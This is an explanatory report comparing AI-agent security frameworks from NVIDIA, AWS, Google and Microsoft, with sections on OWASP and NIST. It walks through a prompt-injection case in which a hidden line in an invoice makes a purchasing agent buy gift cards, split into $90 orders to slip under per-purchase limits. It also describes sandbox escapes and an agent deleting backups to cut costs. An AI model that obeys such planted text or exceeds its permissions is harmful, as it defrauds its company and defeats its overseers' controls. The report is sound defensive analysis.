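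It costs $15 per user per month, or comes as part of Microsoft's E7 subscription. Anyone who manages or sponsors agents, or has agents do work for them, needs a licence. An organisation with 2,000 such people would pay $360,000 a year at the list price.

Only part of the product was generally available at launch. Microsoft's *Choose an ecosystem partner for agent security and governance* states that customers could already use it for agents that work on a user's behalf and for those that work behind the scenes with their own access. Support for agents that take part in a team's workflows was still in public preview, which lets customers try a feature before its full release. Network traffic controls were ready for agents made with Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents without much code, and for agents on users' own devices. Windows 365 for Agents, which gives agents a managed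 cloud computer, was in preview and only in the United States.

Agents that employees install themselves are harder to manage because they aren't registered anywhere. Microsoft first addressed OpenClaw, an always-on assistant that people run on their own machines. Customers in an early-access programme could see which devices had it and block the common ways of running it. Microsoft scheduled more features for preview in June, including one that blocks a coding agent for malicious behaviour, such as trying to send sensitive data out of the company.

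At launch, Agent 365 also had a preview feature that could find agents on AWS and Google Cloud and add them to its registry. Microsoft promised that customers would "soon" be able to start, stop and delete those agents from Agent 365 too. Until then, a company whose invoice assistant ran on AWS could see it in Microsoft's registry but would have to switch it off in AWS.

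## Which controls do the frameworks share, and how does each work?

The table below compares the four frameworks on ten controls, grouped by the stage at which a customer does most of the work. "Required" means the vendor makes the control a condition for the agents its framework addresses, usually with "must" or "require". "Recommended" means the vendor advises the control or offers it as one technique among several. "Partial" means the text covers only some of the control, and "absent" means it covers none of it.

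Google's marks are based on the paper by Díaz and colleagues, and Microsoft's are based on its governance guidance for whole organisations. AWS's marks are based mostly on the four principles it sent to NIST and on its longer account of the matrix, *The Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*. AWS's inventory mark comes from *Securing Multi-Agent Agentic AI Systems With Design Principles and Prioritization Framework* (2026), a paper by Medgyessy, an AWS manager.

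Most of NVIDIA's marks come from its *Security And Governance Model*, part of the documentation for a design called Secure Agent Workspace. In that design, each employee gets a virtual machine, a simulated computer that the company manages, and agents run there instead of on the employee's laptop. The document lists neither text filters nor simulated attacks before release. The marks for those two rows come from the recipe that NVIDIA has since retired and from *A Safety and Security Framework* (2025), which describes AI-driven attacks on NVIDIA's own research assistant inside a sandbox.

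| Stage | Control | NVIDIA | AWS | Google | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build | Inventory and ownership | Partial: a sponsor for each agent in the workspace | Recommended: the customer builds the registry | Partial: human controllers, no inventory | Required |
| Build | Agent identity | Required | Required | Required | Required |
| Build | Least privilege | Required | Required | Required | Required |
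| Build, then after updates | Testing before and after release | Partial: before release | Required | Recommended | Required |
| Deploy | Policy engine | Required | Required | Recommended | Partial: allows or blocks whole tools |
| Deploy | Sandbox | Required | Required | Partial: named, not described | Partial: separates environments and data |
| Run | Filters | Recommended | Required | Recommended | Required |
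| Run | Human approval | Required for changes to company systems | Required at first for high-consequence actions | Required for critical actions | Absent |
| Run | Logging | Required | Required | Required | Required |
| Run | Shutdown and incident response | Required | Partial: off switches from Scope 3 | Partial: users can revoke an agent's powers | Required |

A few of these marks are judgement calls. AWS writes in its principles that agents need their own identities, but its matrix first lists authentication of the agent itself at Scope 3, where agents act without asking. Microsoft is marked "absent" because its guidance has a named person approve each agent's deployment, but doesn't require anyone to approve what the agent does afterwards. A company could meet all ten of Microsoft's baseline requirements and still let an agent pay invoices unsupervised.

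### Build: whose authority does the agent use?

AWS warns about the confused-deputy problem, in which someone gets an agent to use its permissions to do something that person isn't allowed to do. Suppose a purchasing agent always logs in with the finance manager's account, and a trainee who isn't allowed to buy anything asks it for a laptop. The payment system decides whether to accept the order by checking the credentials that arrive with it. Those are the manager's, so the order goes through even though nobody broke into anything.

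NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* reports that the company's red team found several agents that held one employee's credentials but answered any authorised user of the internal network. Anyone who could reach such an agent could use that employee's access. The team could often also extract the credentials and use them without the agent.

The usual remedy is a delegated credential, which records both who asked and who is acting. Díaz and colleagues suggest scoped OAuth tokens. OAuth is a standard that lets a person authorise software to use an account without giving it the password, and the token is the digital pass that the software receives. For the purchasing agent, the steps might be:

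1. The trainee signs in and asks the agent for a laptop.
2. An identity service issues a token that names the trainee and the agent, lists the permitted operations, and expires soon.
3. The agent's call to the payment system carries that token.
4. The payment system looks up what the trainee may do, finds no right to buy, and refuses.

In terms of permissions, a call should succeed only if it lies in the overlap of three sets:

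$$P_{\text{call}} = P_{\text{user}} \cap P_{\text{agent}} \cap P_{\text{task}}$$

Here $P_{\text{user}}$ is what the user may do, $P_{\text{agent}}$ is what the company lets this agent do for any user, and $P_{\text{task}}$ is what the current request needs. Ordinary login systems handle the user's permissions well, but the permissions for a task are much harder to set.

NVIDIA's *What Is Secure Agent Workspace?* describes a signed "delegation record" for each job. It specifies the task, the resources and tools covered, how long the record is valid, and whether a person must review changes. The employee who sponsors the agent can revoke the record at any time. Each tool call also gets its own short-lived credential, which software can trace back through the agent and the workspace to the sponsor. If an agent does something odd, the company can find out which employee it was working for and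 under what instructions.

Delegated credentials don't stop an attack hidden in an invoice. If the finance manager asks the agent to process the post and one of the invoices contains a hidden order for gift cards, the identity check still passes, because the token is genuine and the manager is entitled to buy things. In effect, the invoice's author, who has no authority, gets the deputy to act. No login system can detect the author's involvement, so only the limits on the agent and the task can help.

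A copied key works for whoever holds it, so NVIDIA's design keeps the real key away from the agent. The agent sends its request with a temporary stand-in, and a credential proxy, a small service between the agent and the outside system, replaces the stand-in with the real key. An attacker who takes over the agent then has no lasting key to copy, but can still send requests through the proxy for as long as they control the agent.

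The company also tests the agent before release. It could give a purchasing agent made-up invoices, some valid, some duplicated and some containing hidden instructions, and count how often the agent responds in each way. Each invoice needs several runs because the agent's plans vary. Medgyessy recommends simulation, which estimates how often an agent misbehaves across many synthetic scenarios, but he lists it among the gaps that technology doesn't fully address.

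### Deploy: checking each call

A policy engine checks the agent's proposed tool call, including the payee and amount, against a set of rules. It doesn't read the invoice or the model's reasoning, so wording that manipulates the model has no effect on the engine. An attacker has to get the agent to propose a call that the rules allow.

AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives an example rule for a refund tool. The rule permits a call if the username is "John" and the refund is under $500 (`context.input.amount < 500`), and the engine refuses any call that no rule permits. A company could write similar checks on the payee, currency or delivery address.

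AWS's example states the limit in English as "$500 or less", but the Cedar rule accepts only amounts below $500, so John can't refund exactly $500. This mismatch might briefly confuse someone, but it is safe because the rule is stricter than the description. A rule looser than its description would be worse. Since the two can easily differ, even in a vendor's own documentation, a person reviewing a rule that a model drafted from plain English should test the boundary values.

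The rules need protecting too, because a policy can't constrain an agent that can edit it. In NVIDIA's design, a central service signs each set of rules with a private key, and software in the workspace checks the signature before using the rules. If an intruder changes the $500 limit to $50,000, the signature no longer matches. The workspace also checks that the approved rules are in force before every action.

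Checks on tool calls can miss what an agent does when it runs code. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* explains that the application can inspect a command before it starts but cannot monitor what happens once that command launches another program. An attacker can therefore use a permitted tool to reach a forbidden one. For example, if the rules allow the agent to run tests but not to contact unknown websites, the attacker can hide the web request inside a test.

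A sandbox restricts everything that runs inside it, however it started. NVIDIA's red team treats three restrictions as mandatory for agents that run code. The sandbox must block network connections except to known destinations, which makes it harder to send data out or let an attacker in. It must block writing to files outside the agent's working folder, because some of those files run automatically when a user next opens a terminal. It must also block changes to the agent's configuration files, wherever they are, because commands in those files often run outside the sandbox.

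How well a sandbox contains code depends on what it shares with the rest of the machine. The kernel, the core of an operating system, controls access to memory, files and the network. Containers, a common and lightweight way to separate programs, all use the same kernel, so a flaw in it could let code escape from one container and take over the whole machine. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel, so code that breaks that kernel must also break out of the virtualisation software to reach the real machine.

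Full virtual machines used to start too slowly for it to be practical to create one for every task. AWS runs agents in small, fast virtual machines called micro-VMs, each with its own processor share, memory and files. It creates them with Firecracker, open-source software whose key parts it has checked by mathematical proof. NVIDIA's red team says the extra delay from virtualisation is often modest compared with the time an agent spends waiting for its model. A company can also destroy the machine after each task, or rebuild it every week, so that old passwords and half-finished scripts don't pile up for an intruder to find.

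NVIDIA describes which controls still work as an attacker gets further in. After a successful prompt injection, the network limits, sandbox, credential proxy and policy checks all still work. If the attacker gains full administrator control of the virtual machine, protections inside it can't be relied on. The company using the agent then has only the controls outside the machine: alerts about strange network traffic, an off switch, the power to cancel the employee's login and, if the company set it up this way, secrets that the proxy holds elsewhere. If the attacker breaks the virtualisation layer itself, NVIDIA's design leaves the problem to whoever operates the underlying cloud.

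A sandbox can't filter out harmful requests to a service the agent is allowed to reach. The purchasing agent must be able to reach the purchasing service, and at the network level a fraudulent order looks much like a real one.

### Run: watching, asking and stopping

Many filters are classifiers, small models that score a passage for signs of an attack and block it if the score exceeds a threshold. Simpler software does the other filtering. Microsoft, for example, tells customers to strip scripts from incoming text, limit the type and size of files, and scan images before they reach the model.

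NVIDIA's *Where Security Fits in an AI Agent Stack* adds a useful rule: such scores may reduce an agent's authority but never increase it. If a high risk score on an invoice makes the engine ask about every purchase, a false alarm wastes a few minutes. But if a low score removed the $500 limit, an attacker could escape the limit by fooling the filter.

Human approval works best when it is part of the policy engine. The engine holds the call, shows a person the details, and releases the call only if that person approves. For agents that need approval for every change, AWS wants approvers to log in with more than a password, and wants software to sign each decision and end the permission after a set time. NVIDIA's red team says that software must never reuse an approval. Approving one $450 order for paper shouldn't release the next $450 order, which might be for something else.

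The person approving a payment also needs to see the actual payee and amount, taken directly from the tool call. If the agent writes the summary, an attacker who controls the agent can describe a fraudulent payment as a "monthly stationery order".

Memory, which the table leaves out, matters to every agent that keeps notes between tasks. Díaz and colleagues want memory kept separate for each user, and perhaps for different kinds of work by the same user, so that a false note from one conversation can't influence another. Medgyessy adds that software should check and clean anything before the agent stores it, and keep earlier versions. Suppose the agent saves a note that a supplier has changed banks. A check can catch an obvious command in that note, but it can't tell a false account number from a true one. When the supplier later complains, the company can use the old versions to see when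 the note appeared and restore the previous one. It would be safer to keep bank details out of the agent's memory and look them up in the supplier database, which the agent has no permission to change.

Agents should not be able to alter the logs of their own actions, just as, in AWS's comparison, no company would let employees edit their own audit records. In practice, the software that executes tool calls writes the log, and the agent has no access to where it is stored. Medgyessy recommends write-once storage, which prevents records from being changed or deleted for a set period, and cryptographic signatures, which reveal any alteration. He also wants each record to carry an identifier that links it to the other records from the same job. Without one, it would be hard to connect a payment made by one agent with the invoice that another agent read an hour earlier.

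Permanent logs can conflict with privacy rules. Invoices and emails contain personal data, and Microsoft tells customers to support deletion requests and set retention periods for logs and memories. A company therefore has to decide what to log and how long to keep it before making the storage unchangeable.

NVIDIA's off switch stops the agent's virtual machine and cancels the session that connects to it. A separate step cancels the employee's login if an attacker may have it. The company can then rebuild the machine from a clean image, but this erases any evidence inside, which is another reason to keep the logs elsewhere. Shutting the agent down also doesn't reverse payments that have already gone out.

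### A hidden order in an invoice

The request in the opening example was to pay matching invoices and reorder whatever is short. Suppose one invoice has a line in white text on a white background telling the agent to order gift cards and send the codes to an address, and the model treats this line as part of its task. Díaz and colleagues' sample policy blocks any purchase over $500 and requires the user to confirm one between $100 and $500. They don't mention purchases under $100, so presumably the engine allows them.

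If the hidden line is an instruction to buy $700 of gift cards, the engine blocks the purchase. At $450, the employee has to approve it, so the outcome depends on whether they question why the company needs gift cards. At $90, the purchase goes through without approval, and nobody sees it until someone reads the log or the bank statement.

The attacker can simply ask for the $90 purchase twenty times:

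$$20 \times \$90 = \$1{,}800$$

Each of those calls passes because the rule applies to each purchase separately. The total is more than two and a half times the $700 purchase that the same rule blocked. The attacker doesn't need to know the threshold, because a hidden line can instruct the agent to use small amounts.

A cumulative limit closes most of this gap. Suppose the engine also requires the employee's approval for any purchase that would take the day's unapproved total above $300. The first three purchases come to $270 and pass. The fourth would bring the total to $360, so the engine holds it for approval. If the employee refuses and looks into it, the company has lost $270.

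A patient attacker could stay under the daily limit by having the agent make three purchases a day and still complete all twenty in a week, so the company might want a weekly limit as well. The company should also count the purchases of all its agents together, or the attacker can spread the orders among them. If twenty requests arrive at the same moment, each check might read the total before any of the others has changed it, so the engine has to add each amount to the total before it releases the purchase.

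Not every policy engine can enforce a limit on total spending by itself. According to AWS's *policy schema constraints*, the only context available to a rule in AgentCore is the tool's input parameters, so the rule gives the same result for a $90 purchase on the twentieth call as on the first. A customer would have to track the total elsewhere, for instance in the purchasing tool or through a spending limit on the company card. Google's engine may be able to consider an agent's earlier actions, as a running total requires, although Díaz and colleagues don't give a running total as an example. NVIDIA lists spending limits in a security profile for agents that use approved services before full production.

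Several other controls might catch the twenty purchases, with varying reliability:

- Permissions that follow the task would stop all of them if the employee had asked only for invoices to be paid, because the agent would then have no access to the purchasing tool. They don't help here, since the employee also asked for reorders.
- A list of approved suppliers, which the engine checks against the payee, would stop them unless the gift-card shop is on the list.
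- Google's other sample rule, on emails sent after reading suspicious data, would catch all twenty if the company applied it to purchases and counted every outside invoice as suspicious. It would also interrupt every honest reorder.
- NVIDIA's requirement that a person review each change to a company system has the same effect and the same cost. By the twelfth request for $90, the reviewer may not be reading closely.
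- A filter would stop everything if it recognised the hidden line, and nothing if it didn't.
- Monitoring might notice a burst of identical orders and halt the agent, probably after some had gone through.

The sandbox wouldn't stop any of the twenty card purchases, because the purchasing service is a permitted destination. The agent's separate identity wouldn't stop them either, because the agent is working for an employee who is allowed to buy things. The logs would record all twenty, which would help anyone trying to cancel the cards.

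### Which controls are new?

Most of the controls in the table were in use before AI agents. NVIDIA lists least privilege, isolation, explicit authorisation and auditability among principles from decades of systems security. On its public-sector blog, AWS likewise says that the six areas of its matrix aren't new concepts, but that agents combine them in ways that make a gap or a wrong setting more damaging. A well-run company already has an inventory, separate accounts, sandboxes, protected logs and an incident plan for its other software. Human approval is older still, since accounts departments asked for a second signature on large cheques long before they had computers.

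AWS calls fixed controls outside the agent "genuinely new", while NVIDIA includes much the same idea in its list of old principles. NVIDIA seems closer to the truth about the mechanism, since bank databases have long refused transfers above a clerk's limit, whatever request the clerk's software sent. But AWS has a point about the circumstances. A company can usually inspect ordinary software and fix its faults, but it can't fully predict what a model will do, so it has to rely more on the outside check.

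The controls specific to agents exist mostly because a model may obey text it was only supposed to read, and because it can behave differently on the same input. Filters for hidden instructions address the first problem, as does protecting memory from text that an agent might later treat as fact. Companies repeat behavioural tests after a supplier updates the model largely because of the second. Permissions that change with each request are also largely a response to agents, since a general assistant might do fifty jobs in a day, while a payroll program does one.

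Logs now also include the agent's written reasoning, which can help an investigator see that the agent mistook a hidden line in an invoice for an instruction. This reasoning is weaker evidence than the record of the payment, because it may not be what caused the agent to act.

A company with good ordinary security therefore has many of the controls in the table before it reads any vendor's framework. This makes the frameworks easier to adopt, but it also makes it harder to tell their effect from that of a careful company's existing habits.

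## Where do the frameworks differ, and what do they leave out?

For a company that already has most of the shared controls, the differences between the frameworks matter more. They affect what the company does first, how strict it is with each agent and what it has to buy.

### Where protection starts

NVIDIA's 2025 recipe started with the model. NVIDIA has since moved to controls outside the model, but starting with the model still makes sense for some agents. A rule outside the agent can only act on something ordinary software recognises, such as a payment or a deleted file. If an employee asks the invoice assistant whether a contract allows late fees and it invents an answer, there is no tool call to block. An agent that mostly answers questions does most of its harm through what it writes, so its model's training matters a great deal. Training alone is much less sufficient once the agent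 can pay people, because a single mistake can be expensive.

AWS starts with controls outside the model, mainly because injected text can override a model's instructions. It also makes the less familiar argument that customers want agents because they adapt to new situations, and that constraining an agent only through prompts or training works against this. With a fixed payment limit enforced outside the model, the assistant can still find new ways to match invoices to orders.

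AWS adds some checks on what the agent writes. In its Automated Reasoning checks, a developer builds a formal model of a subject, such as the company's refund policy, and software tests whether the agent's answer is consistent with it. AWS describes the results as "provably correct", but they are correct only relative to the formal model. If somebody enters a refund period of 60 days when the policy allows 30, the check will approve answers that wrongly say 60.

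Google uses both kinds of protection, on the theory that each will catch some of what the other misses. Suppose attacks fool the model 5% of the time, and the outside rules let through 20% of the harmful calls that result. If these failures are independent, the share of attacks that succeed is

$$0.05 \times 0.20 = 0.01$$

or 1%. But attackers can choose what to ask for. If they ask only for $90 purchases, which the sample rules appear to allow, the rules stop nothing and the figure goes back up to 5%. Two layers are still better than one, though by less than the multiplication suggests.

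Microsoft's framework starts at the level of the organisation, with an inventory of agents and their owners, because a company can't limit agents it doesn't know exist. This may be the most useful first step in a large company where any department can build an agent, but an inventory doesn't stop an agent from making a bad payment.

AWS's starting point seems the best of the four for agents that can spend money or delete data, because AWS's limits still hold when the model is fooled. Microsoft's inventory helps a company find out which of its agents can do these things.

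### Should controls depend on autonomy?

AWS makes its controls stricter as an agent becomes more independent, so a company can concentrate its effort on the agents that act alone. Google varies the controls mostly by action, so the same agent may read a document freely but need approval to delete one. Microsoft gives every agent the same ten baseline requirements.

Microsoft's baseline looks wasteful for a harmless agent, but because it applies to every agent, it also covers those wrongly classified as low-risk. Teams that want to launch quickly have a reason to choose that classification. A classification can also become outdated when an agent changes. An agent that answers questions about the lunch menu may gain the ability to order lunch, and nobody may remember to reclassify it.

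A more basic problem with AWS's scale is that it combines what an agent can do to data with how independently it works, as Huang (2025) points out in *Enhancing the Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*. Huang's example is a fraud-detection agent that searches millions of transactions a day and starts its own investigations but can't block a payment or change an account. Its read-only access suggests Scope 1, but its independence suggests Scope 4. Huang also objects to the name "No Agency" for Scope 1, because a read-only agent still decides which records to search and could collect a lot of private information.

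He proposes a grid of nine scopes instead. One axis covers whether the agent reads, writes or does both, and the other covers how independently it works. Each has a value from 1 to 3, and the risk score is their product:

$$\text{risk score} = \text{data operations} \times \text{independence}$$

Separating the two questions is an improvement, but the score is much less convincing. The fraud agent scores 1 × 3 = 3, while an agent that changes data only after a person approves scores 2 × 1 = 2. Yet Huang writes that the fraud agent is inherently lower-risk. The values rank the categories but aren't measurements, so their product looks more precise than it is.

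*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025), from GovTech Singapore and the Singapore University of Technology and Design, instead assigns controls according to an agent's capabilities, such as running code, publishing official statements or carrying out business transactions. The invoice assistant would therefore need controls for transactions that a meeting scheduler in the same AWS scope wouldn't. The paper sorts the controls into three levels by how critical they are, and every organisation must adopt those in the top level.

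Their method also prompts a company to think about failures that don't involve an attacker. For each capability, the company considers how the agent could fail by itself, how somebody could manipulate it, and how one of its tools could malfunction. When assessing the assistant's ability to make payments, a company would have good reason to consider duplicate payments as well as forged invoices. It would still have to judge the stakes, since "business transactions" could mean buying a box of paper or a new factory.

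### How precise are the requirements?

A conformance requirement is a condition that a tester can check and a system can fail. "Keep robust logs" isn't one, because a company that records every payment and a company that records only error messages could both claim to do it.

In *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)*, Errico (2026) criticises a post in Google's Cloud CISO series for lacking conformance requirements and a scheme for classifying actions, though he writes that it supports defence in depth and runtime controls. His criticism is specific to that post. He calls AWS's matrix complementary to his own work and says that his specification formalises the identity and approval controls in Microsoft's guidance.

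Errico, an independent researcher, proposes an open specification as the remedy. A compliant system must intercept each action before it happens and keep track of what the agent has already done. It must check the action against both the company's policy and the user's request, enforce a decision, and leave a record that would reveal tampering. Errico divides actions into four groups:

- Forbidden actions are always blocked, such as deleting the company's main database.
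- Some actions are normally allowed but blocked in context. An agent may read customer records and may send email, but it shouldn't email outsiders straight after reading those records.
- Others are normally blocked but allowed in context, such as deleting records after a user has asked the agent to clean up test data.
- The system defers an action when it can't tell. If an agent starts changing passwords outside the usual maintenance period, the system suspends the action until it has more information.

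Parts of this would be easy to test. A tester could have the agent attempt a forbidden payment, then confirm that no money moved and that the system recorded the attempt. Checking an action against the user's intent is much harder. If a language model makes that judgement, it may have to read the same invoice that fooled the agent. Fixed rules would avoid this problem, but someone would have to work out in advance what each request permits. Requiring an intent check for conformance does not by itself make the check reliable.

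Google's guidance is also more specific elsewhere than in the post Errico criticises. Díaz and colleagues give sample rules on purchases and email that classify actions in a basic way. But these rules are only examples, so a company could reject them all and still say it follows Google's principles.

There is a reasonable case for broad principles, since a hospital and a clothing shop need different limits and detailed requirements can go out of date within months, as Google's product names did. But Khoo and colleagues consider much of the earlier work on reducing agent risks, including Google's paper and OpenAI's recommended practices, too narrow or too broad for organisations to apply.

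Microsoft's ten requirements are closer to a checklist, although "least privilege" is still open to many interpretations. NVIDIA's OpenShell is more exact because software checks whether each policy stays within the company's limits.

### How much depends on the vendor's products?

A company could apply Google's three principles on any platform, while other advice is closely tied to what the vendor sells. The best argument for products is that they include work most customers couldn't do themselves. Few companies could mathematically verify parts of their own virtual-machine software, as AWS did for Firecracker. A good product can also come with safe settings, whereas a customer who builds everything has to find each setting and get it right.

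A company that relies on AWS's protections may find it harder to change suppliers later, though some of the parts are portable. Firecracker and Cedar are open source, and AWS says that AgentCore's monitoring can extend to agents that run elsewhere. Another protection is specific to Amazon Bedrock, AWS's model service, which runs models in isolated networks where neither AWS nor the model's developer can access customers' prompts. A company that left Bedrock would need a similar arrangement from its next supplier.

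NVIDIA's free OpenShell locks customers in much less than its Sentry hardware does. A large organisation that follows Microsoft's advice will probably use Agent 365 or Entra. Before choosing, a company could write down its own limits in plain language, such as the maximum payment and the approved suppliers. It could then keep those limits if it changed vendors, even if it had to replace the software that enforces them.

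### What OWASP's list adds

OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications is useful for comparison because OWASP doesn't sell a cloud platform. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) summarises its ten risks. The table below gives an example of each risk and lists the vendor controls that address it most directly. The example of the deleted backups is OWASP's, and the others apply the risks to the invoice assistant.

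| OWASP risk | Example | Closest vendor controls |
|---|---|---|
| Goal hijack | A hidden line in an invoice tells the assistant to buy gift cards. | Policy engine, filters |
| Tool misuse | Manipulated text gets the assistant to make large payments. | Policy engine |
| Identity and privilege abuse | A trainee uses the assistant to buy something with the manager's rights. | Agent identity, least privilege |
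| Supply-chain vulnerabilities | A plug-in for reading invoices contains malicious code. | Dependency checks, sandbox |
| Unexpected code execution | A spreadsheet gets the assistant to run a script. | Sandbox |
| Memory and context poisoning | The assistant remembers a false change of bank details. | Memory checks |
| Insecure communication between agents | A forged message says another agent approved an order. | Agent identity, in part |
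| Cascading failures | One agent's wrong stock figure causes three others to reorder. | Circuit breakers |
| Exploiting people's trust in agents | A confident explanation persuades an employee to approve a forged bill. | Human approval, in part |
| Rogue agents | An agent deletes backups to reduce costs. | Policy engine, off switch |

Most of this overlaps with the vendors' advice. OWASP also recommends a policy check before each tool call, short-lived credentials, sandboxes and a way to restore earlier versions of memory. It gives more detail about the supply chain. AWS also considers the supply chain broader for agents than for ordinary software because it includes models, plug-ins and tool servers. OWASP recommends that companies keep signed inventories of these components, introduce new versions gradually and compare their behaviour with that of the old ones. The comparison could reveal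 that an updated plug-in had started contacting an unfamiliar website.

Communication between agents is the clearest gap in the ten controls compared earlier. OWASP recommends digital signatures, which show who sent a message, and numbers that can be used only once. Without those numbers, an attacker could copy a genuine message approving a $4,000 payment and send it again. Cisco recommends similar protections in its work on Agent2Agent, a protocol that Google created for communication between agents. These protections go beyond the four vendors' shared controls, but they authenticate only the sender, so a genuine agent that has been fooled can still send a correctly signed, harmful request.

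Two AWS employees, Narajala and Narayan, also propose additions in their ATFAA-SHIELD framework. They recommend attaching cryptographic proofs to an agent's stored memories so that software can detect later changes, such as an intruder's edit to a supplier's bank details. This wouldn't help if the agent had accepted a forged invoice and saved the false details itself, because the proof would then protect the false version. They also recommend dividing approval among several independent reviewers, which makes it harder to get a payment through by deceiving one person. According to Khoo and colleagues' summary, OpenAI's practices include limiting an agent's possible actions and making those actions attributable, both of which the four vendors already cover.

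OWASP's material has gaps too. *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide* (2025) identifies several in a related OWASP document. One is the harm that can arise when individually safe agents work under different policies. For example, one agent might be allowed to edit suppliers' bank details but not pay them, while another can pay suppliers but not edit their details. If an attacker persuades the first agent to change an account number, the second can end up paying the attacker without either agent exceeding its permissions.

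The frameworks also leave out the side effects of security measures. For example, a company might paraphrase messages between agents to disrupt hidden signals, but the paraphrase could turn "pay once the goods arrive" into "pay for the goods".

### What NIST has issued

In January, NIST requested information that it said might inform technical guidelines and ways of measuring agents' security, with responses due by 9 March (Federal Register, 2026). In February, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that a wider NIST initiative on agent standards would extend existing security frameworks to agents and examine whether new models are needed.

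*Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026), which NIST published in May, reports wide agreement among commenters that agents bring new threats and that security concerns are holding back adoption. Commenters also agreed that established security practices still apply but need adapting. This is very close to what AWS told NIST. The summary is a good record of what interested organisations believe, but their agreement doesn't show whether the practices work. Commenters also asked the government for implementation guidance, which suggests that the existing material hasn't met the need.

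NIST's planned control overlays could be more specific. An overlay adapts controls from SP 800-53, NIST's general security catalogue, to a particular kind of system. NIST has proposed one for single agents and another for groups of agents. Even voluntary NIST standards can have commercial effects. The law firm Pillsbury thinks the agent initiative might influence what buyers require of their suppliers and, in regulated industries, what supervisors expect.

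### Scoring the frameworks

In a March 2026 preprint that was also their response to NIST's request, Nguyen and colleagues tried to measure how much the frameworks leave out. They scored 16 frameworks against 193 threats to systems in which several agents work together. OWASP's agentic security documents covered the most, at 65.3%. Google's paper by Díaz and colleagues covered 44.0%. ATFAA-SHIELD covered 62.2%, but that score is for work by AWS employees, not for AWS's matrix or its four principles. Cisco's work on Agent2Agent scored low, largely because it deals only with communication between agents.

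The list of threats needs as much scrutiny as the scores. Nguyen and colleagues assembled a technical description of agent systems, thousands of pages long, with one of its ten parts devoted to NVIDIA's NeMo software. They then used a generative AI model to find about 1,700 candidate threats in it. They write in their abstract that "domain experts" validated the results, but the first review they describe was by one professional with an NVIDIA certification in agentic AI, who removed or revised threats that seemed redundant, wrong or out of scope. One reviewer can catch obvious errors, but without a second opinion we can't tell how many of the judgements another expert would share.

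The prompts also required the model to explain why each threat differed from those facing a single AI system. A model will tend to produce such an explanation even when there is no real difference. For example, one listed threat is that people stop reading approval requests when there are too many, which can also happen with one busy agent. Other threats are specific to individual toolkits for building agents. A vendor's general guidance can hardly be expected to discuss how a toolkit such as CrewAI assigns tasks.

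There is a further problem with the headline result. Nguyen and colleagues state that no framework achieves majority coverage of any of their nine categories, yet OWASP's 65.3% is equivalent to 126 of the 193 threats. If $n_k$ is the number of threats in category $k$ and $c_k$ is the share of them that OWASP covers, its overall coverage is

$$C = \sum_{k=1}^{9} \frac{n_k}{193}\,c_k$$

OWASP's overall coverage of 65.3% is a weighted average of its coverage of each category, so it must cover at least 65.3% of at least one category. The claim that it covers half or less of every category therefore can't also be true on the same measure.

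They might be true on different measures. Each threat gets a score from 1 to 3, and a 2 or 3 counts as covered. If OWASP scored 2 on its 126 covered threats and 1 on the other 67, its average score would be

$$\frac{126 \times 2 + 67 \times 1}{193} \approx 1.65$$

Nguyen and colleagues treat an average of 2 as the minimum a framework should reach. If "majority coverage" means reaching that average within a category, OWASP could cover 65.3% of the threats and still lack majority coverage in every category. But most readers wouldn't understand "majority" that way, and that definition would mean that much of OWASP's coverage was only partial.

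Even a consistent coverage score wouldn't measure how well a framework works. In the study, a 2021 accountability framework from the US Government Accountability Office received a moderate score in 79 risk categories, although Nguyen and colleagues say it contains no specific technical controls. If these categories are the same units as the 193 threats, the framework's coverage is about 41%, only slightly below that of Google's paper, which describes a policy engine and several other technical defences.

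Scores also depend heavily on the list of threats. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026) compares 11 defences against threats to the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. None covers more than 34% of them. OWASP came first in the other study, but its entry here gets 17%, compared with 26% for Microsoft's governance material. The highest score belongs to MCPSecBench, a benchmark that can show a company its agent is vulnerable but doesn't block attacks.

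To estimate how much a framework reduces losses, an analyst would need three more figures for each threat: its share of losses without the framework ($w_i$), the share of that exposure where companies actually install the control ($a_i$), and the proportion of losses the control prevents once installed ($e_i$). Roughly,

$$\text{reduction in losses} = \sum_i w_i\,a_i\,e_i$$

Suppose a framework covers 65.3% of threats, and all threats cause equal losses. If companies install the controls for half of that exposure, and those controls prevent 40% of the losses they target, total losses fall by 0.653 × 0.5 × 0.4, or about 13%. Real threats cause unequal losses, so a framework with much lower coverage could reduce losses more. For example, a strict limit on total payments might take up only one line in a vendor's guidance, but it would reduce losses from hidden instructions, poisoned memories,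 forged messages and the assistant's own mistakes.

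## Do model hardening and attack filters work when tested?

Hardening means retraining a model to resist attacks and refuse harmful requests. Both hardening and attack filters depend on a model's judgement, and both stop many attacks in most tests. But the results depend so heavily on which attacks the testers choose that a score from one test is a poor guide to the score in another.

### What NVIDIA's figures measure

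NVIDIA tested its 2025 recipe by comparing an open model before and after retraining. The content-safety score rose from 88% to 94%, so the failure rate halved from 12% to 6%. But the score combines an outside test with NVIDIA's own, which one of its models judged, so readers can't tell whether the model improved as much on the outside test.

The security score rose from 56% to 63%. This score is the percentage of the garak scanner's probes, each testing one kind of attack, on which the model performs above average, presumably compared with other models. It doesn't measure the share of attacks the model blocks, so the seven-point rise could accompany a large or a small fall in successful attacks. If the average model resists 70% of the attempts in some probe, for example, a model that improves from 69% to 71% raises its score, but one that improves from 20% to 69% does not.

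NVIDIA's post also reports no test of an agent using tools. The scores measure how a model answers prompts. That is some evidence about a chatbot, but very little about whether the invoice assistant would act on an instruction hidden in an invoice. NVIDIA has tested agents separately, with help from the security company Lakera, for *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems*.

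### Attacks hidden in cloud logs

In *LogJack*, Shah (2026) tested models and filters on an agent that uses tools to work out why a company's software has failed. The agent reads logs, the records that software keeps of events and errors, and can run commands to fix what it finds. Software often copies a user's input into its error messages, so an attacker can put text in front of the agent by causing an error, without having access to the company's systems.

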